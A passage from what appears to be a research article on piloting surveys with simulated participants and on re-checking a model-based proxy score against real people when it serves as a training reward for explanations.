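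The criticisms were about as good on average with simulation as without it, and the main difference was in coverage. The simulation found 49 serious problems that the plain model missed, and missed 11 that the plain model found. These counts do not isolate the effect of the simulated participants, because the system also used a newer Claude model (Opus 4.8) than the baseline (Opus 4.6). Only two of the six participants in the human pilot commented at all, so the comparison with it is not evidence against a careful interview in which people think aloud while answering.

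Twelve researchers then tried the system on their own studies. One was surveying women in Ethiopia about digital finance. A simulated participant who had said she owned no phone objected when a later question asked whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. The researcher had recently found and fixed similar problems in the field. The researchers lowered the system's severity ratings four times as often as they raised them, and five of the eleven who reported on their time had spent longer than they would have reviewing without it. Some distrusted the simulated people but still found the criticisms useful. One simulated person struck a researcher as a 1980s stereotype of India.

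A pilot like this might have caught the problem in Chen and colleagues' furniture study, where several people took the definition of a positive importance score as an instruction to answer "yes". But a language model that already knows what importance scores are might never make that mistake. False alarms take the researcher some time to read, but a misreading that no simulated participant produces goes unnoticed, just like an explanation that a screen drops. Finding no problems with simulated participants is therefore no reason to skip a pilot with real people.

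### Repeating the human check during training

Everything above assumes a fixed set of explanations. When the stand-in's score is the reward for training a model to write explanations, the explanations change with every update, so a human check of the first ones soon covers text the model no longer writes.

Suppose that before training people score 62% and the stand-in 78%, and that after training the stand-in scores 92% on the new explanations. Subtracting the original 16-point difference gives an estimate of 76% for people. That figure is a guess, and people might still score 62%, because the correction requires the human answers and the further model answers to come from the same population. Here the human answers are about the old explanations and the further model answers are about the new ones.

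Optimisation also tends to make the difference larger. Suppose the amount explanations help people has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the stand-in's score for each one contains an unrelated error of the same size. If both are normally distributed, the explanation it ranks best of 16 will look about 12 points better than average, and half of that advantage will be error. For the best of 1,000, the apparent advantage is about 23 points and the error about 11. People still gain in this example, but the stand-in overstates the gain more as the search widens. Reinforcement learning can go further and produce text unlike anything in the first check, such as the rambling solutions of Kirchner and colleagues' prover. Nobody has measured the stand-in's errors on such text.

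The remedy is to collect new human answers on the current explanations at intervals. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, and after every 100 the trainers test 100 people, half of whom read the current explanations and half the original ones. This would take 1,000 sessions of 80 answers, compared with about 8,000 sessions for rewarding the whole run with human answers. Each group would give 4,000 answers per check, enough to detect a change of about 3 points if people were equally skilled. If their skill varied, only a larger change would be detectable. If the stand-in's score has risen since the last check and people's has not, the trainers can go back to the version that last passed.

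Researchers may also want to retrain the stand-in on the new human answers, but they can't then use those answers to correct it, because prediction-powered inference assumes that the model has not trained on the human sample. A stand-in that had memorised 200 people's answers would show no error on them, and at λ = 1 the formula would return the stand-in's own average. The next check therefore needs new participants. It also needs a new estimate of λ, because if training has pushed the stand-in's accuracy close to 100%, its answers barely vary and carry almost no information about which cases people find hard.
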